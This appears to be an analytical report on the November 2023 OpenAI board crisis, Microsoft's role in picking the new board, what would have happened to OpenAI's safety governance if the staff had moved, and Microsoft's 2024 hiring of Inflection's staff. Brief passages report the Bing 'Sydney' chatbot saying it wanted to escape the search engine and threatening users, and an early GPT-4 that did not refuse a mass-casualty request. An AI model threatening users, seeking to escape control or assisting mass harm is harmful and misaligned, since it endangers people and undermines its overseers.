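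Sutskever's reversal encouraged Altman's supporters. Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott at Microsoft that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked, "For real this time?", she replied, "It seems so," and explained that Sutskever had signed the letter. Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement bringing the team together, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk).

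But Sutskever could not reinstate Altman alone. He needed a majority of three of the four directors, so even with D'Angelo's vote he would have needed Toner's or McCauley's. Nobody outside the board could vote the directors out. The talks therefore continued for almost two more days, and the directors could still ask for something in return.

Microsoft's offer to Altman and the private assurance that the staff cited in their letter probably did more to change the directors' minds than the later public job guarantee. Scott posted that guarantee at 6:31 a.m. Pacific on Tuesday, a full day after Murati thought the board was about to resign. Fortune (2023), however, credited Nadella with having "shrewdly forced the board's hand" through a blanket job guarantee.

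### Choosing the new directors

By Tuesday the negotiations were mainly about who would sit on the next board. That morning Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish". The plan was then a board of five, and the only new member he could confirm was Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of the candidates, and Nadella added Brad Smith to the conversation.

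The version of the thread first made public hid the names of the candidates who were not chosen. GeekWire reported most of them after Nadella's testimony in May 2026. Scott's "strong, strong no" was for Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game executive and investor, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

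The executives were more enthusiastic about other candidates. Scott called Belinda Johnson, a former chief operating officer of Airbnb, "great". Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Smith recommended Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive, as "solid, thoughtful, calm", and Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix, as "firm, practical, while also a good listener". Scott listed half a dozen more people. When he jokingly added himself, writing "I can quit for six months and do it", Nadella gave the suggestion a thumbs down.

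Later that day Altman proposed a board of three: Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, whom the staff had named in their letter. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal. Smith warned Altman that his future "would be decided by Larry", meaning Summers, whom Smith considered smart "but so mercurial" and "too risky a proposition". Altman said he would accept the arrangement. "It's bullshit but i want to save this," he wrote, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number to call him that night.

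Microsoft appears to have had more power to keep people off the board than to put its own choices on it. Its executives suggested or praised 11 people whom they did not later rule out. None of them joined the board that week, though Desmond-Hellmann joined later. The two people Nadella opposed never joined, but the texts do not prove that his objections were the reason. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts.

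None of the people Microsoft suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up", and had proposed "mostly general business leaders". That was a sensible priority for a company that depended on OpenAI's products, but the departing directors had a wider duty. They had dismissed Altman because they could not trust what he told them, and a board without safety expertise would have to rely even more on management to explain the risks.

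### What the old board won

OpenAI announced the agreement at 10:03 p.m. Pacific on Tuesday, and the changes took effect on 29 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Taylor and Summers joined D'Angelo.

The outgoing directors obtained three concessions. Altman did not get his board seat back, so for the time being he could not vote on his own supervision. He also had to accept an internal investigation into his conduct, as Fortune (2023) reported. Shear had promised a similar inquiry two days earlier, but new directors would now oversee it. D'Angelo kept his seat, although the staff had demanded that every director resign. He knew the evidence against Altman and could explain it to his new colleagues.

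These were modest gains for a board that had begun the week with the power to dismiss anyone at OpenAI. Two new directors could outvote D'Angelo, and Altman was running the company again before anyone had investigated him. He was also kept off the board only until March 2024. Still, the settlement was better for the old directors than the staff's original demands. In their letter, the staff called for all of the directors to resign and did not ask for an investigation.

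### Whether Microsoft chose the board

Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that the texts showed a profit-making corporation "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". According to GeekWire, Nadella said in court that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussions about directors and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one.

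The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had very little direct contact with the nonprofit's directors during the crisis and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior staff. OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the letter. Microsoft gave its views on the new board only indirectly, through Altman, after the directors had agreed in principle to his return, and its role was "not decisive".

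The CMA's description fits the selection of directors better than Toberoff's does. If Microsoft had been choosing the board, it would hardly have accepted Summers over its president's objections or left D'Angelo in place. But the CMA's phrase "indirectly consulted" is mild, given that Altman asked Microsoft's leaders whether they could "live with" his proposal. He expected to depend on Microsoft's money and computing after his return, so he had good reason to avoid proposing directors whom Nadella opposed, even if Nadella had no formal veto.

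The CMA also addressed a narrower question than the one Musk's lawyers raised. It found that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy, but a company without that control can still change the outcome of a crisis. The CMA itself accepted that without Microsoft's active support, Altman "may not have been reinstated".

The order of events suggests that this support mattered a great deal. OpenAI's executives, its investors and much of its staff were already pressing for Altman's return by Sunday night, but the directors appointed Shear anyway. They gave way two days after Nadella's announcement. Sutskever's reversal and the size of the staff revolt also contributed, though the revolt relied on Microsoft's promise of jobs. Altman would probably have returned even without the offer, because the board had no replacement whom the staff would follow. But the directors could have held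 out longer and might have won stricter terms.

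## What would have become of OpenAI's safety governance

Toner said that Microsoft's offer changed the board's view of how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. The directors had to consider how effective OpenAI's safeguards would be if the people who built its models worked somewhere else. A charity's directors keep their legal duties when employees resign, but those duties do not extend to the employees' new company. Even if a research team leaves, which can happen in a day, a contract still binds the companies that signed it, but only for the work it covers.

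The table shows what would probably have happened to each of the main safeguards in place in November 2023 if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft.

| Safeguard | What it was attached to | After a move to Microsoft | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty to the mission | The charity, OpenAI, Inc. | Still binding on the board, with no force at Microsoft | High |
| The Charter | OpenAI | Still OpenAI's policy, with no claim on Microsoft | High |
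| Profit caps | The capped-profit company | No cap on the new laboratory's profits | High |
| Power to declare AGI | The nonprofit board | Limited to OpenAI's own systems | Medium, because the contract terms are not public |
| AGI carve-out | The 2023 agreements | In force, with little new research left to protect | Medium, for the same reason |
| Deployment Safety Board (DSB) | An arrangement between the two companies | Probably continued for GPT-4, unclear for new models | Low |
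| Superalignment and its 20% of computing | A team, and OpenAI's promise to it | Many researchers gone, the promise left behind | High for the promise, medium for the researchers |
| Preparedness | A team | Its leader gone and its rules unfinished | High for the leader, medium for the rest |
| White House commitments | Both companies' public promises | Microsoft's own promises would have covered the new laboratory | High, though the promises were voluntary |

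### The board's duty and the Charter

McCauley had joined the nonprofit board in 2018 because she saw OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported. Nobody at Microsoft would have had a comparable duty. Directors of a wholly owned subsidiary normally run it for the benefit of its parent. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had confirmed in court that he had a duty to maximise Microsoft's profit, according to Luciano-Adams. Smith's lawyers could have written a safety mission into the founding papers of Microsoft RAI Inc., but Microsoft, as its only shareholder, could have removed it.

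OpenAI's 2018 Charter explained how it would pursue its mission. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also worried that developers might race each other without time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI. It would settle the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

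A mass departure would have made it easier for OpenAI to stop competing, since few of its researchers would have remained. Assisting another project would have been harder, because Microsoft's exclusive licence probably would have prevented the board from letting a company such as Anthropic build on GPT-4. The board could still have offered money, safety research and the help of its remaining staff. The directors would also have found it awkward to treat Altman's new laboratory as the safer project, because they had just dismissed him for a lack of candour.

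Some former employees doubt that the Charter ever restrained OpenAI. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that it was a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic talent "while providing no real check" on the company's growth (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he said that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. His description goes too far for November 2023, when the directors did use their duty to the mission to dismiss a chief executive, although the dismissal lasted less than a week.

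The profit caps were already due to loosen. Luciano-Adams reported that, under the 2023 agreements, Microsoft's $92 billion limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Four increases would have taken it to about $190 billion. According to Schizer, the nonprofit's fixed share was about $6 billion, or 2.2% of the first $275 billion, and each increase for investors would have reduced what was left for the nonprofit. The nonprofit would have had no claim on the profits of Microsoft RAI Inc.

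The nonprofit board also decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so the directors could have used this power to keep the most advanced systems out of Microsoft's commercial products. But the power covered only what OpenAI had built. If Altman's team had developed AGI at Microsoft, a declaration by the old board would probably have had no effect, unless the team had relied on OpenAI research that the licence excluded.

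A different contract term, the ban on Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI, would have given the directors more influence over the new laboratory. They could have refused to lift the ban, or lifted it only in return for outside safety reviews or a share of computing power for safety research. This influence over Altman's work would have been unusual, because they would have had to exercise it by negotiating with Microsoft or suing it.

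### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

The companies set up the DSB's review process in 2021, before any regulator required one. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, describes the procedure. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a further product. Their teams then documented for the DSB the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. Their work could include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. GPT-4 and several other models went through the process. Microsoft separately reviewed each product that used a model before releasing it.

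Three disputes show how this worked in practice. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the nonprofit board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book. This reflects badly on Altman's reporting but fairly well on the DSB, which had evidently not approved everything the company wanted.

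Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not tell the nonprofit board about that either. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before February 2023, when it became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine.

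Semafor reported that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested GPT-4 in India. In a letter to Altman, US Congress members Warren and Trahan noted that Microsoft had initially denied testing the model there without approval, then reversed its position.

*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, did not consider the model in India a huge risk in itself but worried about the precedent. Her concern is reasonable, because a company that skips a review when little is at stake has no established habit of waiting for one when a model is dangerous. The company that skipped the review in India was also one of the two that ran the DSB.

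The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, was about an attempt to avoid a review. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). According to AI Directory, a minor website that summarised her testimony, she had checked with Jason Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's, and had made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. This is very probably the GPT-4 Turbo episode in Sutskever's memo.

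Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on these assumptions, and Murati's account contradicts the first. Sutskever, who had put the accusation in his memo, testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. If Murati is right, the DSB reviewed the model because she checked what Altman had told her, and it might not have done so if she had believed him.

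The members of the DSB could evidently withhold approval from a model that reached them, but they could not ensure that every model was sent to them for review. The quality of the reviews is also open to question. According to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, Toner testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, because there was no clear-cut way to test whether a model was safe.

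One of OpenAI's outside testers had similar doubts. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz describes a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI expected to refuse all unsafe requests. It did not refuse when he asked how to kill the most people possible. He still supported the launch because he thought the benefits would far outweigh the harm, but he told OpenAI that it did not have the model "anywhere close to under control" and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. His results suggest that OpenAI's methods were improvised while the DSB relied on them, although they do not show how the released model behaved, because he tested an early version.

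If the staff had moved, GPT-4 and products built on it would probably still have needed the DSB's approval. But many of the people who had prepared OpenAI's side of the reviews would have become Microsoft employees, and Shear would have had to replace them from a much smaller staff. Microsoft could also have argued that a model trained entirely by its new laboratory was outside the DSB's authority. Neither company has published the terms that governed the DSB, so we cannot know whether that argument would have succeeded.

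### Superalignment and Preparedness

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The company gave them four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised them 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by that date. That share would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more, falling to 10% of the total if capacity had doubled.

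The researchers could have taken their ideas and skills to Microsoft, but not OpenAI's promise of computing power. Altman would have had to persuade Microsoft to make a similar promise when it was already diverting processors from its own AI teams. A new laboratory under pressure to train its first model would have had a strong reason to put safety research second. Staying at OpenAI did not guarantee the team's future either, since the company dissolved it in 2024.

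OpenAI formed the Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. According to The Edge Singapore, it was one of three safety groups, alongside Superalignment and a "safety systems" group that dealt with current products such as GPT-4. Aleksander Mądry, on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led Preparedness. He was among those who resigned on the Friday, so the team had lost its leader before the other employees wrote their letter.

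OpenAI was still writing its safety rules, a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" mentioned in Microsoft's paper for the UK summit, when Microsoft made its offer. On 18 December, OpenAI published guidelines that let the directors hold back a model even if management considered it safe (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, 2023). Mądry's team would send a monthly report to an internal advisory group, which would pass its recommendations to Altman and the board. In November the directors could already give the company orders, but they had no such reporting process to warn them of a dangerous model.

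If Mądry and his colleagues had moved to Microsoft, they might have completed the policy there. They would then have sent their reports to Microsoft's managers instead of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test new models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Because both companies had made these commitments, they would have covered OpenAI's staff at either one.

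Microsoft had also promised to arrange for independent experts to test new and highly capable models it might train itself, including for dangers in biology and cybersecurity. That promise would have applied directly to Altman's laboratory. But Microsoft was still building its capacity to organise such tests, and no regulator could have fined it simply for failing to run them. At most, the US government could probably have treated a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

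### Microsoft's safety arrangements in 2023

Microsoft had a much larger compliance system than OpenAI. Its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook, required teams to assess the likely effects of an AI system and to tell customers about its limitations. The Office of Responsible AI set company policy and worked with designated staff in each division. A red team established in 2018 tested AI products and was independent of the groups that built them. The Responsible AI Council, where senior managers settled difficult cases, was above both the office and the red team.

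Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, who co-chaired the council, would have had the seniority to stop a dangerous release, but they would also have been supervising a laboratory they had just helped to create.

Most of Microsoft's rules were about finished products. In its paper for the UK summit, the company described filters for harmful text, tests of whether a chatbot's answers matched its sources, and gradual releases. For the development of the most advanced models, it referred readers to OpenAI's policies, and it published comparable rules of its own only later. If OpenAI's researchers had moved, Microsoft would have become responsible for decisions it had left mostly to them, such as whether a model was too dangerous to keep training.

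Microsoft's record with Bing was mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's staff had warned Microsoft against launching the chatbot too early, but Microsoft went ahead. When the chatbot began to insult and threaten users, Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations. In its paper, Microsoft lists this limit among the steps it took to manage risk, along with several rounds of red teaming before the first release. The red teaming either missed the problem or did not delay the launch.

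In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. It also reported that a Microsoft vice-president had told the team that Nadella and Scott were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said it was spending more on such work overall. It still had its rules and reviewers, but fewer people to raise problems while products were being designed.

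### If nearly everyone had left

If 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit board would have kept its legal powers, the Charter, the contracts and ChatGPT, but it would have had about 70 people to run a service with many millions of users. The most immediate safety problem might have been in ChatGPT, because few engineers would have been left to notice misuse or repair a failing safeguard.

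Most of the safety researchers would have been together at Microsoft, still working alongside the people whose models they studied. OpenAI's board would no longer have overseen them, and they would have had to appeal Altman's decisions to Nadella. The old board would have kept some influence, mainly through the ban on AGI research and the cap on the size of Microsoft's models, for as long as the board had the money and determination to enforce them.

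### If half had left

If the board had held out, about 385 people leaving would have been close to the most likely outcome. That would have produced two laboratories with access to GPT-4, each with part of a safety team. If OpenAI had kept its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team, losing half the team would have doubled each remaining researcher's share.

The DSB would have changed the most. Its members would have represented two direct competitors, so OpenAI's reviewers would have had more reason to scrutinize Microsoft's plans, and Microsoft more reason to withhold details of unreleased products. Microsoft had already bypassed the DSB once, when the companies were on better terms. The two companies might also have started the kind of race that OpenAI had warned about in its Charter. In that respect, splitting the staff between them could have been worse for safety than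 nearly everyone moving to Microsoft.

### If only Altman's circle had left

The safeguards would have survived best if only about 30 people had followed Altman and Brockman. OpenAI would have lost its director of research and the head of Preparedness, but it would have kept most of its other safety staff. The directors would have shown that they could dismiss a chief executive and keep the company running. Shear could have finished the Preparedness policy with a board that wanted to use it. Microsoft's new team would have been too small to train a successor to GPT-4 for some time.

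This was also the least likely of the three outcomes, because so many senior researchers had sided with Altman. If it had happened, the board would have been stronger inside the company, but OpenAI would still have depended on its main supplier of computing, Microsoft, while Microsoft funded a rival team.

### Would independent oversight have ended?

According to Robertson and colleagues, Shivon Zilis, who left OpenAI's nonprofit board earlier in 2023, testified that Nadella's remark about being "below them, above them, around them" described complete control. She called this "terrifying" because it was not what she and her colleagues had been fighting for. Zilis has children with Musk and appeared as his witness. Her reading is too strong for November 2023, because Nadella was describing technology rather than control of the company. It would have fairly described Microsoft RAI Inc., where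 Microsoft would have owned the laboratory, paid its staff and supplied its computers.

David Meyer thought oversight had suffered even without the move. The day after the settlement, Meyer (2023) predicted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that the episode would take OpenAI "further away from its safety-first roots" and that Nadella would meet less resistance to his "need for speed".

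If Markov is right that OpenAI's commitments were never a real check, little would have been lost. McCauley's testimony partly supports him. She described growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight, just when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Directors learned from social media that ChatGPT existed, so they were not supervising its release.

OpenAI's board was weak, but it could be strengthened, and within a month of the crisis OpenAI had given its directors an explicit power to block releases. Employees of a Microsoft subsidiary could have asked for a similar power, but Microsoft could have refused, or granted it and later withdrawn it. Absorption would almost certainly have ended oversight by people with no duty to investors. The immediate loss would have been modest because the directors knew so little, but absorption would also have removed the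 chance to improve their oversight, which was a larger loss.

### Would an emptied OpenAI have slowed development?

Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission was the closest anyone came to defending this outcome at the time. Campbell later gave a related reason to think OpenAI could do without rapid growth. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed large amounts of computing but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". On that view, a small nonprofit laboratory studying safety could still have been worthwhile after its best-known researchers had left.

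Had OpenAI's researchers moved to Microsoft together, they would probably have lost only a few months. Google and Anthropic would not necessarily have slowed down in the meantime, and might have hired some of OpenAI's former staff. The world's most advanced models would therefore have been delayed by less than Altman's team was.

The board could have lengthened that delay by enforcing the ban on AGI research and the cap on model size. This is the strongest argument for letting the staff leave, but it depends on a charity with little money winning a long dispute with the company that supplied all its computing. Toner's own testimony also counts against it, because the offer would have given her little reason to reconsider if she had expected a move to Microsoft to slow development much.

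### Would Microsoft have been more careful?

Semafor criticised the secrecy around the India test but acknowledged the opposing view that Microsoft had historically been a corporate leader in AI safety and ethics. Microsoft made a similar case for itself in its paper for the UK summit. It also supported government licences for the most capable models, which would have subjected its own new laboratory to outside control. Because Microsoft was much larger than OpenAI, it had more to lose from a scandal and more lawyers to warn it of the risks.

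Regulation provided limited safety oversight. In November 2023 no US law required a safety review before a company released a model. An executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October told the government to make developers report safety tests of very large models, regardless of company size. Meyer wrote that hiring OpenAI's staff would "arguably have been a merger of sorts" and would have set off "alarm bells" among antitrust regulators. Those regulators would have looked mainly at whether the deal harmed competition, not at whether the next model was safe.

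Microsoft would probably have been more careful than OpenAI about privacy, offensive content and what it told business customers, because it had staff and rules for those problems. There is much less reason to think it would have been more careful about building powerful models. It had launched Bing's chatbot over OpenAI's warnings, and it had no published rule for deciding when to stop training a model. Its reviewers would also have been new to such decisions, and most people with experience making them would have been working for Altman.

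## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff in 2024

In March 2024, four months after Altman returned to OpenAI, Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of another AI laboratory, Inflection AI. The hiring is the closest thing to a test of Microsoft's plan for OpenAI, which was never carried out, although Inflection was a much smaller and weaker company.

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted as emotionally intelligent. CRN's *Microsoft Hires Multiple Inflection AI Leaders* reports that Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Bill Gates. Suleyman publicly invited OpenAI's staff to join him during the OpenAI crisis, and by spring 2024 he was working for Microsoft.

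### Eighteen days from letter to announcement

The fullest account of the deal is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), although it redacts the prices and most of the staff numbers. The companies had a letter of intent by 1 March, and Microsoft's board papers on the deal date from 12 March. Nadella told Altman about the deal on 18 March, according to Fortune China (2024), and announced it the next day. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new unit responsible for the Copilot chatbot and other consumer products, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.

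Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees and to one recruit who had not yet started. The "vast majority" accepted, while a few stayed or went elsewhere.

Before making the offers, Microsoft obtained a waiver in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring. It also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology as it stood on the date of the agreement. Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how the company could use the money. It promised to lend back some of the engineers it had hired so Inflection could keep operating during a transition period. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters around the same time.

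In November 2023 Microsoft drafted the papers for a new subsidiary in about a day. The Inflection deal took more than 18 days, even though Inflection was willing and had only about 70 staff. The exact figure isn't public because the CMA redacted the date the talks began. Settling legal claims and rights to technology takes longer than moving people to a new employer. Altman's colleagues could have started sooner because Microsoft already had a licence from OpenAI, but they would have done so without a waiver.

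### The cost per person

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). About $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. The table compares the $650 million with Microsoft's $25 billion estimate for OpenAI.

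| | Inflection, March 2024 | OpenAI, November 2023 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 70 | About 770 |
| Total | $650 million | $25 billion |
| Average per employee | $9.3 million | $32 million |
| Latest valuation of the company | $4 billion | $86 billion |
| Total as a share of the valuation | 16% | 29% |
| What the money was for | Licence and waiver | Staff pay and equity |

The average is a little higher if it covers only the people who moved. If 60 of the 70 moved, for example, it would be $10.8 million.

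The table's cost per person is about three and a half times as high for OpenAI, but the two totals cover almost entirely different things. The $650 million went to Inflection, which used it to pay off its investors, as GZERO Media reported. It did not include the new employees' pay at Microsoft, which the CMA redacted. The $25 billion was for OpenAI's employees and included nothing for OpenAI itself. Microsoft's full cost per person at Inflection was therefore higher than $9.3 million, and the real gap between the two cases was probably smaller than the table shows.

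The cost of the waiver is the most useful figure for judging the OpenAI plan, because Microsoft had no such waiver from OpenAI in November 2023. The Inflection waiver cost roughly $430,000 per employee. At that rate, a waiver for all of OpenAI's staff would have cost about $330 million, a small addition to $25 billion. But OpenAI's directors would have had little reason to sell one at that price while they were trying to keep their company together.

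### What Inflection did next

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned from consumers to business customers. It planned to license its latest model, Inflection-2.5, and to sell access to it through Microsoft's Azure cloud and other channels. A new management team followed in May. In August the company limited how many messages free users could exchange with Pi to reduce the strain on its processors. It also let them export their conversations.

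Inflection survived, but within five months it was scaling back Pi, the product most of its staff had worked on. It could limit use of Pi because few people used it and nobody paid for it. Without its staff, OpenAI would have had a harder time, because it had paying ChatGPT subscribers to serve and no agreement obliging Microsoft to lend back the engineers it hired.

### Why hiring a team counted as a merger

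Competition authorities normally review purchases of companies. Microsoft had not bought Inflection, but the CMA investigated the deal and decided on 4 September 2024 that it was a merger under UK law. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Microsoft/Inflection Sets the Roadmap for CMA Analysis of “Acquihire” Transactions* (2024), this was the first published decision by a competition authority on an "acquihire", in which a company takes on another firm's team instead of buying the firm.

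UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it can be less than a whole company, but it must be more than "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that anyone could buy or hire separately. The UK Supreme Court explained the distinction in 2015, in a case about SeaFrance, a cross-Channel ferry operator that had gone out of business. The test is whether the buyer gained more than it could have found on the open market, and whether that was because the assets had already been working together.

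Microsoft argued that it had only hired people, who had resigned individually and accepted separate offers that did not depend on how many colleagues accepted. It said it had bought the licence so that they could use what they knew without being sued. Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and its former employees were working on Copilot, so in Microsoft's view no part of Inflection's business had continued inside Microsoft.

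The CMA looked at the result instead of the legal form. It reasoned that AI models and chatbots quickly become obsolete, so the rights to an existing model are worth little without experts to keep developing it. It therefore saw the development team as the core of the business and concluded that hiring the team could amount to acquiring an enterprise, even without other assets. Microsoft had gained a team "with established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" that could start immediately. The licence strengthened this conclusion, but the CMA considered the staff and their know-how sufficient without it.

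Microsoft's point about individual offers was weak because it had bought a waiver covering the hiring before making any. Its point about Pi was stronger because Inflection kept the product. But the law requires only part of a business to move, and the CMA found that at least the development of consumer AI had moved. Nadella later explained that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" at OpenAI, which fits the CMA's view that a team can be worth more than its members hired one at a time.

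The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's UK revenue was too small, so the CMA used another test, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some product or service. It measured UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and put the combined share of ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi at 60% to 70%. Copilot and Pi had at most 5% each. On this measure, the deal passed only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. The CMA (2025) later decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

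### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA then considered whether competition would suffer, and found that Inflection had been too weak for its loss to matter. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the data and was much smaller than the ninth. Visits to Pi barely grew in early 2024, while visits to many rivals rose sharply. Most competitors knew little about Inflection's products and saw limited value in their emotional intelligence. The CMA found no evidence in Microsoft's internal documents that the company had been watching Inflection closely. Inflection's business service had hardly begun, and the potential customers who spoke to the CMA saw nothing distinctive in it.

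A similar review of OpenAI's staff would have started the same way but probably been much harder to finish. Several hundred OpenAI researchers and their know-how would clearly have counted as an enterprise, and OpenAI was clearly not a minor competitor. Microsoft could have argued that ChatGPT would stay with OpenAI, but it made the same argument about Pi, and the CMA still attributed Pi's share of visits to the team that had left. A better defence would have been that Microsoft already had influence over OpenAI, so there was less competition between them to lose.

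A review might also have come too late to change much. UK law does not require companies to report mergers in advance, and the CMA's own monitoring staff identified the Inflection deal. The CMA reached its decision 169 days after the announcement, partly because the companies missed its deadlines for providing information. By then Inflection's former staff had been at Microsoft for months, and a regulator cannot order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

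### The US inquiry

In the United States, companies had to report mergers and acquisitions worth $119.5 million or more in 2024 (Redmond Channel Partner, 2024). Microsoft paid more than five times that amount. But US rules generally do not treat hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence as buying assets, so Microsoft could argue that it had nothing to report.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil subpoenas to Microsoft and Inflection, asking for documents going back about two years. According to a June 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted by Siegler, the agency wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection while avoiding a review. If the FTC found a violation, it could ask a court to fine Microsoft and suspend the transaction. Microsoft told GeekWire it was confident that it had complied with the reporting rules, and said the deal had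 let Inflection continue as an independent business.

The FTC does not appear to have announced any finding on Inflection. It has continued a broader investigation of Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 this investigation included the company's decision to cut funding for its own AI projects after its deal with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the investigation was accelerating in February 2026, and that the FTC had sent new questions to at least half a dozen competitors about Microsoft's licensing and other business practices.

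### Inflection's safety promises

Like Microsoft and OpenAI, Inflection had made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, as Daily Maverick's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) noted. It was also a public benefit corporation, so its directors had to balance profit against a stated public purpose.

Inflection kept these obligations when the staff left. It still owned Inflection-2.5, so it still had to keep its promises about that model, but almost everyone who had built and tested the model now worked for Microsoft. Microsoft's own White House commitments covered the team's new work, but Microsoft did not take on Inflection's duty to a public purpose.

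There is little public evidence of whether Inflection kept its promises. In May 2024, two months after losing its staff, it joined Microsoft and 14 other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required each company to publish a safety framework for its most advanced models. Microsoft published one in February 2025, but Inflection does not appear to have done so. The reason may be harmless, since a company that has stopped training leading models has less need for such a framework, but a laboratory's promises can also lapse when its staff leave, without anyone openly breaking them.

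### Microsoft's rules for its own models

In February 2025, 11 months after Suleyman's team arrived, Microsoft first published a framework for deciding when to stop developing a dangerous model. Under the revised version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company tracks five dangerous capabilities: helping make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out serious cyberattacks; completing expert-level work autonomously; escaping human control; and manipulating people on a large scale.

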